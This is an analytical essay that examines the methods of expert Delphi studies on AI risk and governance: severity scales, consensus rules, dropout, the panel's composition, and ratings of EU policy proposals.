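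Panellists had to decide for themselves what "pragmatic" and "cost-effective" meant, and they imagined quite different policies. One panellist rating dangerous capabilities assumed controls on computing power and compulsory testing before release. Another, rating misalignment, attributed much of the reduction in risk to slowing AI progress. A panellist rating loss of human agency assumed little more than labelling and takedowns, and expected them to leave large gaps. Another objected to the words "cost-effective", arguing that nobody cuts costs on nuclear safety.

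The 12% for dangerous capabilities is therefore an average over several imagined futures, some with strict regulation and some with hardly any. It cannot show that a particular policy would fail to bring the risk below 10%. Differences between the risk estimates also cannot show which risks are easier to fix, because the people who rated one risk may have imagined stronger measures than those who rated another.

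Saeri and colleagues accept that the short description added noise. They chose it because a more specific one, such as spending a fixed percentage of GDP, would have anchored people on a number whose practical meaning even experts would not know. Six people who tested the questionnaire took the phrase to mean realistic near-term measures. This is somewhat reassuring, but comments from the full panel show that ideas of what is "realistic" varied widely.

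Another weakness of the comparison is that panellists gave both answers for the same risk, so they knew the second should be lower. One noticed that answers on overreliance shifted by about five points and wondered how much of the shift came from a habit of adjusting by round numbers. The reduction was statistically significant for all 24 risks, but this mainly confirms that people expect less harm when they imagine additional safeguards.

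The business-as-usual scenario isn't a forecast, since it assumes that governments add no safeguards. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk. Is governance keeping up?* reports that the Trump administration has issued an executive order on voluntary government access to advanced models before their release. If such measures count as additional safeguards, the scenario no longer applies, and nobody will be able to check its 21.5% estimate directly against what happens by 2030.

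### Who is vulnerable and who is responsible

The panel rated vulnerability and responsibility from 1 to 5. It considered AI users and affected stakeholders (people affected by AI decisions even if they never use AI) highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks. Developers of general-purpose AI usually had a median vulnerability rating of 3 or 4, because they face lawsuits, regulation and damage to their reputation. Infrastructure providers, which supply computing power, cloud services or data, were the least vulnerable, with a median of 2 for most risks.

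Responsibility ratings largely reversed the pattern for vulnerability. Across most risks, median responsibility ratings were 4 or 5 for general-purpose developers and governance actors (governments, regulators and standards bodies), and 2 or 3 for affected stakeholders. Panellists rated infrastructure providers low on vulnerability and comparatively low on responsibility.

Among the 14 sectors, the panel rated information, finance and national security the most vulnerable. The information sector includes publishing, broadcasting and telecommunications. Health care had high ratings for loss of privacy, discrimination and unsafe reliance on AI. The panel put accommodation and food services near the bottom, but that category also contained religious and civic organisations, so its median rating is a poor guide to the vulnerability of either group. One panellist thought the rating too low because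 it covered these organisations, and pointed to a 2022 cyberattack on the International Committee of the Red Cross that exposed the data of more than 515,000 vulnerable people.

Saeri and colleagues distinguish two kinds of disagreement in these answers. Who is exposed to a risk is mostly a factual question, so better evidence could narrow disagreement about it. Who should bear responsibility depends on moral and legal views, such as whether a company that rents out computing power should answer for what its customers do with it.

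The responsibility rating also combined whether an actor ought to lead, whether it has the skills and resources, and whether its actions contribute to the harm. An actor can meet some of these criteria but not others. One panellist gave governance actors a low rating for fraud, arguing that calling a regulator responsible for AI fraud is like calling a judge responsible for crime, because a regulator's job is to make someone else deal with the problem. Another argued that makers of chatbots are no more responsible for call-centre workers who lose their jobs than makers of solar cells are for coal miners, and that this duty falls on the employers who adopt the technology. Both may have agreed with the majority on the facts but understood "responsible" differently. Saeri and colleagues list the single rating among the study's limitations.

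The term "vulnerable" caused similar trouble. The organisers had defined vulnerability as exposure and sensitivity together, which left panellists to decide how to rate an actor with only one of these. On attacks against AI systems, one panellist argued that users suffer the consequences but developers and deployers are exposed to the attack.

Still, the main pattern is unsurprising and probably robust. The public is also the most vulnerable to plane crashes and nuclear accidents, while engineers, manufacturers and regulators are responsible for preventing them. Saeri and colleagues argue that compulsory standards, liability and enforcement address this split between vulnerability and responsibility in those industries, and that AI largely lacks them. Since a company that slows down to make its product safer bears the cost while everyone benefits, they conclude that voluntary action will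 not be enough.

This conclusion is the organisers' own argument, and the panel did not vote on it. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the project's summary page, says the experts "point to" the need for enforceable rules and international coordination. Some panellists did call for regulation in their comments. But the questionnaire did not include a comparison of policies, and according to the paper, the study did not examine which mitigations would work, what they would cost or what side effects they might have.

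### The top three concerns

Each panellist could choose up to three risks that worried them most over the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks appeared on 26.8% of lists, more than any other risk. Power centralisation followed with 23.5%, then disinformation and influence with 22.1%. Loss of consensus reality (the splintering of people's shared picture of the world) and dangerous capabilities each appeared on 21.6%.

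If each expert had chosen three risks at random, each risk would have appeared on 12.5% of lists. The most frequently chosen risk appeared on about twice that share, but nearly three-quarters of the panel left it out. The experts gave many different answers about which AI risks are most urgent.

The choices also only partly matched the severity ratings. Weapons and power centralisation were near the top of both lists. Competitive dynamics tied for the highest severity but was not among the five most chosen concerns, while overreliance on AI ranked eighth among concerns but only twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may choose risks outside their own field because they hear a lot about them, or may care about harms that the severity scale measures badly.

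The severity ratings for weapons and cyberattacks also come from the 84 panellists who claimed expertise in that risk, whereas the list of concerns comes from the whole panel. Specialists know more about their own risk, but they may have chosen the field because it worried them. Saeri and colleagues mention this as a possible source of bias, but its size can't be determined from the study.

### Why the 24 probabilities do not combine

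If the 24 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be one minus the chance of avoiding them all. With the lowest values consistent with the results, 10% for 18 risks and 5% for the other six, that is 1 − 0.9¹⁸ × 0.95⁶, or about 89%.

The risks are far from independent, however, and the same event often falls under several of them. An attack with a biological weapon made using AI would count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If the AI company had rushed the model out to beat a rival while regulators did nothing, the attack would also count under competitive dynamics and governance failure. At the extreme, if every catastrophe under any heading also counted under dangerous capabilities, the combined probability would be 21.5%. The panel's answers are consistent with either extreme and everything in between.

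Panellists also differed over whether to count indirect causes. One gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it leads to racing and unsafe deployment, which cause harm. Another gave lack of transparency a low rating because other risks on the list already covered its consequences. Adding up the figures would count some catastrophes several times and others once, depending on who rated which risk.

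Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined probability, and they warn against inferring a high one from the results. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), a press release about the study, also warns against aggregating the figures. But in the same release Neil Thompson, one of the organisers, calls it deeply worrying that experts see a 10% chance of catastrophe "across so many areas". The number of areas is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the same possible disaster can raise the estimates for several of them. To get an overall probability, a study would have to ask for it directly.

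### What counts as a catastrophe

TechTarget calls the study's threshold for catastrophe deliberately high, which is true of a million deaths but much less so of $100 billion in losses. Treating the two as equivalent would value each death at only $100,000. Because the panel could reach the top level through any of ten kinds of harm, the easiest one to reach matters most.

In testing, the organisers found that some risks already caused more than $10 billion of damage in a year, so they raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion. "Severe" losses still ended at $10 billion, which left a gap in the scale, and one panellist asked where to put a loss in between. Saeri and colleagues had decided against a sixth level because it would make the questionnaire more tiring without improving it enough.

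The higher threshold did not solve the problem for everyone. Several panellists treated it as a five-year total, so that losses of $20 billion a year were enough to meet it. One wrote that scams using AI were already catastrophic on that reading, and another wrote the same of cyberattacks. A third calculated that putting a million software engineers on $100,000 a year out of work for one year would count as catastrophic, even if AI had made society much better off.

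Panellists who reason this way should put nearly all their points on the top level, while those who picture a million deaths may put almost none there. Averaging their answers gives a moderate probability that neither group believes. These different readings of the scale may explain part of the wide spread in the answers, but the published comments are only a selection, so we can't tell from them how many panellists read it each way.

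The scale also doesn't specify whether to count total harm or only the harm that AI adds. A panellist rating unequal performance gave the example of a formula that overestimates kidney function in some patients, who then miss out on transplants and may die. The estimate could include all those deaths, or only the deaths beyond those that would occur with the likely alternative, such as a blood test that the same patients might not be able to afford. Cybercrime raises a similar question because it would cause large losses even without AI. A high probability of catastrophe from AI-assisted crime could mean that AI will make crime much worse, or only that criminals will use AI for most of what they already do.

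Intangible harms are even harder to place on the scale. Saeri and colleagues concede that permanent authoritarian rule may be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million, though both death tolls sit at the top of their scale. Panellists can picture an attack more easily than a gradual loss of social trust, which may have raised their estimates for security risks relative to the others.

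The scale had no suitable entry for AI welfare, the possibility that AI systems themselves could suffer. One panellist was more than 99.999% sure that there was no risk, but thought the remaining possibility included suffering far beyond that of all factory farming. Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of their charts and asked readers not to treat its low ratings as a judgement that it is unimportant. However, they still included it in their statement that all 24 risks have at least a 5% chance of catastrophe.

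They reply that comparing such different risks needs a common scale, and that they adapted the best one they could find. They suggest a separate Delphi study to agree on which harms are equivalent. Their reply seems a fair defence of using the scale to sort risks roughly into more and less severe, but a poor one of reading the percentages literally. The paper describes the percentages as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies.

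### Comparison with forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower estimates. Saeri and colleagues cite figures of 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, compared with 21.5% in their own study for dangerous capabilities alone. But the tournaments set the threshold at about 800 million deaths, 800 times the Delphi study's, and did not count financial losses as an alternative. These definitions must account for much of the gap, since events that kill 800 million people are a small fraction of those that could kill a million or cost $100 billion.

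Nobody knows how much of the gap would remain if both groups answered the same question, but Saeri and colleagues expect that some would. They recruited specialists in AI risk because generalist forecasters lack the knowledge to tell 24 technical risks apart. They acknowledge that such specialists often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters, people with a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be more worried than other experts.

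However, the researchers say that their results agree with estimates from forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude. They cite a Metaculus question about an AI incident that causes 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. Its death threshold is a thousand times lower than the study's and its financial threshold is twice as high, so the match is loose. An order of magnitude is also a wide margin. If the panel put a risk at 20%, a forecast of 2% would still count as agreement, even though it is well below the 10% threshold in the study's headline finding.

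## Feedback, dropout and the consensus rule in the 272-expert study

The figures in the 272-expert study depend on who joined the panel, what the organisers showed panellists between rounds and who stayed to the end. Saeri and colleagues claim that the panel reached consensus on many questions about vulnerability and responsibility, based on a numerical rule that the paper and its supplement state in three different ways.

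### Who joined the panel

Saeri and colleagues recruited panellists by emailing people from a database of conference attendees, authors and professional referrals, asking participants to nominate colleagues, opening a public form for self-nomination, and approaching others through professional networks. They could track responses only for the first two routes, where 163 of the 826 people invited (20%) completed the survey. If they counted those 163 on the same basis as the 272, the other 109 panellists (40%) nominated themselves or were recruited through professional networks. They don't report how many came by each of those two routes.

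A 20% response is not unusually low. In the Delphi study behind DELPHISTAR, a guideline for reporting Delphi studies in the health and social sciences, 91 of 1,072 invited experts (8%) completed the first round, according to *Delphi studies in social and health sciences*. Why people took part matters more. Saeri and colleagues mention worry about AI risk as a possible source of bias, and it probably influences who fills in a public form unasked more than who accepts an invitation. The paper does not compare the answers of invited and self-nominated panellists, which would have given some idea of the size of this effect.

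Panellists needed either at least two years in a relevant job (for example at an AI laboratory, government AI agency or think tank) or at least three substantive research contributions on AI governance and risk. The organisers checked this with screening questions. Of the 272 panellists, 228 met both criteria, 41 met only the experience criterion and three met only the research criterion.

Panellists judged their own expertise. On average they claimed expertise in between eight and nine of the 24 risks, and 57% claimed it in governance failure. The 120 "experts" on dangerous capabilities are therefore people who work on AI risk and consider themselves knowledgeable about that topic. Some may test models for such capabilities every day, while others may only have read about them.

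Nine panellists worked at frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models. They made up 4% of the 227 people in the organisers' breakdown by type of employer, while 45% worked at universities. Staff at these companies may know things about unreleased models that the rest of the panel doesn't, and could share some of them in their comments. But even if all nine had been among the 120 people who rated dangerous capabilities, and had put the chance of catastrophe 20 points lower than the others did, they would have lowered the mean by only 1.5 points.

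Saeri and colleagues report that 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America, but this figure excludes the 61 panellists whose region the paper doesn't give. Of the other 211, the paper lists only two as African and three as Latin American or Caribbean.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that two of the bank's staff joined the panel. Two people could not have moved most of the averages far. Two of the paper's authors also list the bank as their employer. According to Saeri and colleagues, the bank did not influence how they collected, analysed or reported the data.

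### Panellists as authors

The paper has 188 authors. Five formed the core team, and Saeri and colleagues say that many of the other 183 were panellists. If all of them were, authors made up about two-thirds of the panel. The acknowledgements list 54 more panellists by name and mention an unstated number who chose to remain anonymous.

Readers know who many of the panellists were, but not what each of them answered. The organisers removed names from the comments and published a selection without identifiers, so panellists could still change their minds without losing face. Anyone who knows the names and employers of most of the panel may still be able to guess who wrote a distinctive comment, especially in small groups such as the 34 people who claimed expertise in environmental harm.

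The effect of offering authorship on panellists' answers depends partly on when they learned of the offer. Someone who expects to be named on the paper may avoid writing anything that would embarrass them if a colleague recognised it. Saeri and colleagues do not say when they offered authorship or what panellists had to do to earn it.

If panellists had to finish all three rounds to become authors, authorship gave them a strong reason to stay. Some panellists were probably credited without finishing. If all 183 authors outside the core team were panellists, the paper names 237 panellists, but only 214 completed the last round. The organisers may still have reserved authorship for those who finished and thanked the others in the acknowledgements.

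An incentive to stay is mostly an advantage because it can keep dissenters on the panel, but it can also keep people who have lost interest and hurry through the last questionnaire. An author credit may also affect who signs the paper once the results are known. Co-authors reviewed and edited the text, so they could object if they thought the organisers had misread the panel. But anyone who rejected the conclusions could decline to be an author, so a long author list does not show that the whole panel endorsed the paper's arguments.

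Journalists may also mistake a panellist for an independent commentator. Andrew Gamino-Cheong, co-founder of the AI governance company Trustible, told TechTarget that one of the study's biggest takeaways was the "consensus" that the groups most vulnerable to AI risks were the least responsible for them. TechTarget described him as a participant but didn't mention that he is also one of the paper's authors.

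### What panellists saw between rounds

Panellists received histograms of the group's ratings and summaries of the written comments, followed by the comments themselves. A language model wrote at least some of the summaries. The supplement to the paper by Saeri and colleagues reproduces one about misalignment, the risk that AI systems pursue goals of their own, under the label "AI-Generated Summary of Expert Comments".

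The summary begins with the experts who expected substantial to severe harm. It includes one panellist's prediction that by 2030 AI models could complete 40- to 80-hour engineering tasks on their own. On the scenario with pragmatic mitigations, it states that "skepticism dominates". The opposing view, that AI has no goals of its own and any harm comes from human values built into it, appears near the end.

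Panellists could open the full list of comments behind the summary, but it had only twelve, while 125 people claimed expertise in misalignment. Even if each comment came from a different person, fewer than one in ten had written one. "Dominates" in the summary therefore describes the views of the few who chose to comment, and a panellist in a hurry could easily have taken it to describe the whole group.

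Some panellists clearly read one another's comments. One panellist who rated toxic content complained that other experts underestimated how often users deliberately provoke AI systems into producing it. Another was surprised that more people did not consider the arts and recreation sector at high risk from toxic content, and linked to a news investigation of chatbots that had flirted with minors. A third dismissed the argument that bias comes from developers' choices of data and training as "hand-waving". These panellists were exchanging arguments and evidence, the kind of feedback that improved answers most in some laboratory experiments.

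One panellist's comment on unequal performance suggests one way that summaries can mislead. The panellist quoted two remarks as "other experts' comments", but one of them begins "Experts raise fundamental questions about how to judge harm", which reads more like a line from a summary than something a panellist would write. If it came from a summary, the panellist treated a language model's paraphrase as a colleague's opinion.

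Under CREDES, a checklist for Delphi studies that *Youth-developed recommendations on public health planning for future pandemics* reproduces, researchers should review and pilot everything they give the panel to learn how it affects judgements. Saeri and colleagues state that they reviewed and verified all AI-assisted content. They could not have piloted summaries of comments before the comments were written, but they could have shown half the panel the comments with summaries and the other half the comments alone, then compared how the two halves revised their answers.

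To save time, the organisers also pre-filled the later questionnaires with each panellist's earlier answers. The saving was considerable, because someone who claimed eight risks faced up to 224 ratings of vulnerability and responsibility, plus 16 sets of probabilities. But since only changing an answer took effort, pre-filling worked against the histogram's influence toward the group's answers and may have reduced convergence. It also makes an unchanged answer ambiguous, because the panellist may have weighed the group's arguments and rejected them, or may have scrolled past the question.

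### What the paper leaves out about the rounds

The text of the paper does not report how far answers moved between rounds. Readers therefore can't tell whether the mean chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities rose or fell to 21.5%, or whether the panel already agreed in September that AI users were highly vulnerable. They also can't tell whether answers would have kept moving in a fourth round after November.

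This matters because Saeri and colleagues justify the repeated rounds partly by their effect on disagreement. They say that panellists who misunderstood a definition can correct themselves, and that the rounds help to distinguish "stable consensus from premature convergence". Readers would need the ratings from each round to check either claim. In Dalkey's experiments at RAND, a given level of agreement was a weaker sign of accuracy after feedback than before it. The organisers have put their data online, so other researchers may be able to compare the rounds.

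It is also unclear how often panellists saw one another's severity estimates. The procedure section describes feedback in rounds two and three. The supplement labels its example of vulnerability feedback as coming from both rounds, but its example of severity feedback as coming from round three only. If panellists received severity feedback only once, they had one chance to revise their probabilities of catastrophe, the study's most quoted numbers, in response to the group. For those estimates, the study would have been closer to a two-round Delphi.

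Saeri and colleagues considered consensus criteria based on stability but rejected them as less transparent to report and harder for readers to interpret. They call the results for a risk "stable" if at least ten people rated it. This is a minimum sample size, which a risk could meet even if every rater had changed their answer in the last round.

### The 58 who left

Of the 272 panellists, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds. The other 58 could have shifted the averages if they held different views from the people who stayed. The mean for the whole panel is the mean of the finishers weighted by 214/272 plus the mean of the leavers weighted by 58/272. Suppose that the finishers put the chance of catastrophe from some risk at 20% on average:

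| Average the leavers would have given | Average for all 272 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 15.7% |
| 10% | 17.9% |
| 20% | 20.0% |
| 30% | 22.1% |

Dropout is unlikely to explain the highest estimates, because their means would have stayed well above the study's 10% reference level even if every expert who left had answered 0%. It matters more for risks with estimates close to 10%. If the experts who finished averaged 11% and those who left would have averaged 5%, the mean for the whole panel would be 9.7%. This assumes the same dropout rate in every group of raters, and the paper gives no dropout figures for individual risks.

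Claims of consensus are more sensitive to dropout than averages are, because a few dissenters can decide whether an item passes. Suppose 79 of 100 raters finish and 72 of them (91%) rate an item within one point of the median, which meets a 90% rule. If five of the 21 who dropped out would have rated it further away, only 88 of the 100 would be within one point, and the item would fail.

Dissenters may leave a Delphi panel more often than others because they keep seeing that most people disagree with them. But people with strong minority views may care most about putting them on record, and a busy person with ordinary views may leave just because the questionnaire is too long. In Holey and colleagues' study of twelve health students, agreement with one statement rose only because two people who disagreed with it skipped a round, but a case that small can't show that dissenters are generally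 more likely to leave.

Organisers can test whether dropout skewed the results by comparing the first-round answers of leavers and finishers. If the two groups answered alike, dropout probably did little harm. The text of the paper by Saeri and colleagues does not include this comparison.

The paper also doesn't make clear whether the published means include answers from people who dropped out. The number of raters it gives for each risk counts everyone among the 272 who claimed expertise in it, not only those who finished. If the organisers kept the dropouts' last answers, no one's opinion was lost, but the averages would combine answers reconsidered after two rounds of feedback with answers from people who had seen one round or none.

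### Three versions of the consensus rule

In the methods section, Saeri and colleagues define consensus on an actor's vulnerability or responsibility as at least 90% of ratings within one point of the median and more than 60% exactly on it. In the supplement, the second threshold is more than 50%. In the notes to their charts, they mention only the 90% test.

Suppose 100 people rate how responsible AI developers are for a risk. In the first case, 38 give a 5, 55 give a 4, five give a 3 and two give a 2. The median is 4, 98% of the ratings are within one point of it, and 55% are equal to it. In the second case, 33 give a 3, 34 give a 4 and 33 give a 5. The median is again 4 and every rating is within one point of it, but only 34% are equal to it.

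| Version of the rule | 38 fives, 55 fours, 5 threes, 2 twos | 33 fives, 34 fours, 33 threes |
|---|---|---|
| Methods section: 90% within one point, over 60% on the median | No consensus | No consensus |
| Supplement: 90% within one point, over 50% on the median | Consensus | No consensus |
| Chart notes: 90% within one point | Consensus | Consensus |

Saeri and colleagues explain in the supplement that they added the condition about the median so that a panel split evenly over three points would not count as agreeing. The version of the rule in the chart notes would count it as consensus. With such a split, a third of the panel thinks developers are only moderately responsible and another third thinks they are primarily responsible, which is a real disagreement about policy.

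The chart notes may be a shortened description of the full rule, in which case the charts themselves are correct. Even then, readers would not know whether the threshold for the median was 50% or 60%. Saeri and colleagues call their threshold "conservative" and say that items meeting it reflect genuine agreement. That fairly describes the rule in the methods section, but not the one in the chart notes.

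### Why panellists agreed more at the top of the scale

Saeri and colleagues checked for consensus on how vulnerable each type of actor is to each risk, such as AI users to loss of privacy. Experts reached consensus on 81% of the actor-risk pairs with a median rating of 5 ("extremely vulnerable") and 14% of those with a median of 3 ("moderately vulnerable"). The researchers conclude that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable and diverge on the middle of the scale.

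Part of this gap comes from the scale. Ratings can't go above 5, so they can spread only downward from a median of 5, but in both directions from a median of 3. Suppose that panellists' underlying opinions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, and that anyone who would go above 5 chooses 5. If the curve is centred on 5, about 93% of ratings are 4 or 5 and 69% are 5, so the panel meets all three versions of the rule. If it is centred on 3, about 87% of ratings are between 2 and 4 and 38% are 3, so the panel fails all three, even though opinions are equally spread out.

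A median of 5 also guarantees some agreement, because more than half the panel must have chosen 5. It therefore always meets the supplement's condition that over 50% of ratings fall on the median. A median of 3 can occur without such agreement. If 40 people choose 1, 20 choose 3 and 40 choose 5, the median is 3 although most of the panel holds one of two opposite views. The panel may therefore have been divided on some of the cells labelled "moderately vulnerable", with few panellists thinking that the actor was moderately vulnerable.

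A real difference probably remains after allowing for this. It is easier to agree that the public is exposed to disinformation than to decide how exposed a cloud provider is, and panellists interpreted "vulnerable" in different ways. But 81% and 14% don't measure the size of that difference. It would be fairer to compare cells with a median of 5 to cells with a median of 1, where the scale imposes the same limit from the other end, or to report the spread of ratings in each cell.

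### How other Delphi studies define consensus

Delphi studies have no single accepted threshold for consensus. *Delphi studies in social and health sciences* reports that the DELPHISTAR panel kept an item if at least 75% of respondents gave it one of the two highest ratings on a seven-point scale. *A Delphi-method-based consensus guideline for definition of treatment-resistant depression for clinical trials* grades consensus as strong at 95% agreement or more, moderate at 61% to 94% and weak at 51% to 60%.

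The two cases above show how much a finding of consensus depends on the rule. In the first, 93% of the panel chose 4 or 5. That would pass a rule requiring 75% in the top two ratings and would count as moderate consensus on the graded scale, but it fails the rule in the methods section of the 272-expert study. In the second, 67% chose 4 or 5, which fails the 75% rule but also counts as moderate consensus on the graded scale. Readers therefore learn very little from a headline that reports "consensus" unless it also gives the rule.

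A consensus rule based on the top two ratings tests whether experts agree in one direction, for example that developers bear a lot of responsibility. A rule based on distance from the median tests whether they gave similar answers anywhere on the scale. The median rule suits the 272-expert study better because it can also detect agreement that an actor has little responsibility.

Neither kind tests whether agreement lasts. *Workplace Strategies to Reduce Burnout in Veterinary Nurses and Technicians* did test this, by requiring at least 75% endorsement in two consecutive ratings. The panel met that standard after two rounds, and the organisers cancelled the remaining ones.

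Reporting guidelines focus more on when organisers choose the threshold than on the threshold itself. Under the CREDES checklist, organisers should define consensus in advance unless the study is exploratory. They should also state what will happen to each item in the next round, when the study will stop and what they will do if the panel does not agree. *Expert Consensus Develops Multidisciplinary Pathway for Cancer Pain Management in Italy* followed CREDES and the reporting criteria of a 2014 review of Delphi studies by Diamond and colleagues. It set its threshold beforehand and allowed statements that fell short to be reworded and voted on again. Rewording can remove an ambiguity, but it also gives the organisers another chance to get agreement.

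Saeri and colleagues also cite Diamond and colleagues' review as a source for their consensus criteria. They do not state when they fixed the criteria, or what would have led them to stop before three rounds or continue beyond them. This matters less than it would for a clinical guideline, because no recommendation depended on the panel's vote, and the organisers published the median ratings whether or not the panel agreed. But a rule fixed and published in advance would have made clear which of the three versions applied.

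Such gaps are common. Schifano and Niederberger (2025), in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, reviewed health studies published between 2018 and 2021 because researchers had seldom systematically documented how they ran Delphi studies. Saeri and colleagues did publish their data, so others can recount the cells under each version of the rule.

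## Rating proposed AI rules: the European Policy Delphi and the Millennium Project study

Saeri and colleagues asked their panel who should deal with each AI risk, but did not ask it to compare policies. In two earlier studies, experts rated proposed rules. In mid-2024 Ojanen and colleagues ran a Policy Delphi, the variant meant to bring out opposing positions, with 29 European specialists, mostly policymakers, researchers and staff of non-governmental organisations (NGOs). They published it in December 2025. In late 2023 the Millennium Project, a Washington think tank that links futures researchers around the world, ran a Delphi on rules for AGI in real time, without separate rounds. Both panels rated many proposals highly, and the organisers of both studies did not ask what the proposals would cost.

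### The European panel and its two rounds

Ojanen and colleagues invited 203 people from universities, think tanks, companies and EU institutions. Twenty-two answered in the first round: eight academics, seven people from NGOs and think tanks, five policymakers from the European Commission and Parliament, and two people from industry. The second round opened three weeks after the first closed and had 19 respondents, only 12 of whom had answered in the first.

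The paper reports that 63% of round-two respondents (12 of 19) were "returning". Those 12 were 55% of the 22 people who started, whereas 79% finished all three rounds of the 272-expert study. The ten who left included both industry respondents, one of whom had called the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, "Too complex, definitions too broad and ambiguous". One new person from industry joined for round two, which dealt with concrete policies.

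The results cannot show how far opinions changed between rounds, because panellists never rated the same item twice. Ojanen and colleagues wrote new questions for round two, partly because newcomers had no earlier answers to refine. This makes the study closer to two linked surveys than to a standard Delphi study. The organisers saw no systematic difference between returning and new respondents' answers, but with 12 people in one group and seven in the other, they could have noticed only a large one.

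### What the panel wanted and what it expected

In round one, panellists rated eight statements about the future for desirability and probability, each on a scale from 1 (very undesirable or very unlikely) to 5 (very desirable or very likely).

| Statement | Mean desirability | Mean probability |
|---|---|---|
| Treaties or international bodies provide robust global AI governance by the end of the decade | 4.38 | 2.91 |
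| The EU sets up new forms of participation in AI governance, such as citizen panels | 4.14 | 2.82 |
| Public digital infrastructure and open-source systems become a core part of the EU's success | 3.95 | 3.09 |
| The European AI Office becomes a powerful enforcer within five years | 3.91 | 3.23 |
| The AI Act's risk-based approach proves future-proof | 3.70 | 3.10 |
| Safety concerns lead to severe restrictions on larger models in the next few years | 3.33 | 2.68 |
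| EU regulation drives companies, investors and skilled workers elsewhere | 1.86 | 2.64 |
| AI develops too fast for governments over the next ten years, leaving regulatory gaps | 1.67 | 4.18 |

Ojanen and colleagues call the pattern a "desirability-probability gap" and conclude that the panel saw the most desirable policies as some of the least feasible. All six outcomes the panel wanted scored lower on probability than on desirability, and the two it feared scored higher on probability.

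The conclusion is too strong, though. The panel gave the lowest probability to an exodus of companies, which it did not want, and the next lowest to restrictions on large models, which it wanted only mildly. The median probability for both global governance and citizen panels was 3, which the questionnaire labelled "neutral", and 28% of the panel thought robust global governance likely or very likely. Panellists could have chosen "neutral" because they thought the odds were even or because they had no idea. They strongly wanted global governance but were unsure whether it would come.

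The difference between a policy's desirability and probability scores is also of little use, because a point on one scale is not equivalent to a point on the other. For example, someone who rates a policy "very desirable" and "likely" shows a gap of one point but is optimistic about it. The panel also judged global governance by the end of the decade but citizen panels with no deadline, so its doubts about the two are hard to compare.

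Policymakers should also distinguish "improbable" from "infeasible". Whether the EU sets up citizen panels depends largely on the Commission and Parliament, where five of the 22 respondents worked, so a low score may be a forecast that politicians will choose not to. Ojanen and colleagues quote former Commission president Jean-Claude Juncker's remark that leaders know what to do but not how to get re-elected afterwards, which describes unwillingness. They suspect that talk of an "AI race" also widens the gap by making strict rules look like a way to lose. This is plausible, but the survey didn't test it.

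### Whether enforcement matters more than drafting

In round two, 18 panellists rated the importance of six ways to keep the AI Act useful as the technology changes. Sufficient resources for the AI Office and national authorities came first, with a mean of 4.44 out of 5 and top marks from 12 panellists. Updating the law through secondary legislation came next at 3.94. A technology-neutral definition of AI and the risk-based approach both scored 3.61, and standard-setting with industry scored 3.56. Regulatory sandboxes, in which companies experiment under supervision before they have to comply fully, came last at 3.39.

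Ojanen and colleagues conclude from this and the written comments that the durability of AI regulation depends more on implementation and enforcement than on its scope or technical drafting. They point out that EU policy has relied heavily on technology neutrality and sandboxes. The order of the scores supports their conclusion, but no question asked the panel to compare enforcement with drafting, and at least half of the panel rated each of the other five as important too. The wording probably also contributed to the result, since hardly anyone will say that *sufficient* resources are unimportant, whereas people can dislike a particular tool such as a sandbox.

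The comments are better evidence than the scores. Several panellists complained that the Commission had enforced EU data protection law weakly, and one wrote that the EU needs competent authorities that can both enforce and advise. Ojanen and colleagues also cite a history of European telecommunications law by Ibáñez Colomo, who found that lawmakers' lasting commitment mattered more than clever drafting. Ojanen and colleagues argue that the shortage of industry respondents hardly affects this finding, since companies want legal certainty too. They may be right, but the panel included only one person from industry, which is too few to confirm it.

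When the EU's Digital Omnibus, a package that loosens its digital laws, was still a proposal, they saw it as a test of that commitment. The part on AI took effect in July 2026 and, as the National Law Review reported, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

### The case for seeking disagreement

A standard Delphi study suits questions on which a group can converge on a best estimate. Ojanen and colleagues argue that AI governance is different because policy questions have no single correct answer, the technology changes quickly and scientists disagree about it. Governments therefore gain more from a range of options, with the assumptions behind each, than from one compromise that the next generation of models may make obsolete. Rating probability and desirability separately also reveals obstacles that a single score for support would hide.

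Their data offer some support for this. Panellists gave AI similar numerical risk ratings, but their comments revealed a split between those concerned with near- and medium-term harms to society and those concerned with long-term threats to human survival, so the ratings alone would have suggested agreement. When asked in round two whether international cooperation should focus mainly on the safety of the most advanced systems, panellists were divided (mean 2.68, standard deviation 1.29).

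The argument remains untested, however, because nobody put the same questions to a panel that was working towards consensus. Most of the panel also agreed on the points behind the study's two main findings, and Ojanen and colleagues say they found more consensus than they had expected. One reason may be that few respondents came from industry. When 80% of the panel disagreed with continuing to rely on industry self-regulation, the people most likely to defend it were almost absent.

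The consensus rule is another reason. It adds up the share of answers on any two neighbouring points of the scale and counts 60% as low consensus, 70% as medium and 80% as high. As with the loosest version of the rule in the 272-expert study, a panel spread over three points can meet it. On the probability of global governance, 32% said unlikely, 36% neutral and 23% likely, which counted as low consensus. By contrast, 58% agreed or strongly agreed that the EU should regulate the chips and computing power behind AI, which counted as no consensus.

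The organisers also did little to clarify the disagreements they set out to study. Panellists were most divided in round two over a new scientific body for AI (standard deviation 1.57). But the question gave as examples both an equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews research, and a "CERN for AI", modelled on the particle physics laboratory. One panellist wanted the CERN for AI to have 100 billion euros over ten years. Panellists who seem to disagree may have had different bodies in mind, and a further round could have asked about each separately.

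### The Millennium Project's panel

The Millennium Project's rules came from an earlier phase of its work. Its report on the Delphi study, *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024), describes 22 questions that the organisers submitted to 55 leading experts. According to its slides, *AGI Global Governance Study* (2023), they interviewed about 25 of these experts and documented the views of the other 30. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is included on the basis of material from YouTube and his company's blog. The organisers drew up 41 possible rules and five models of global governance from the experts' views.

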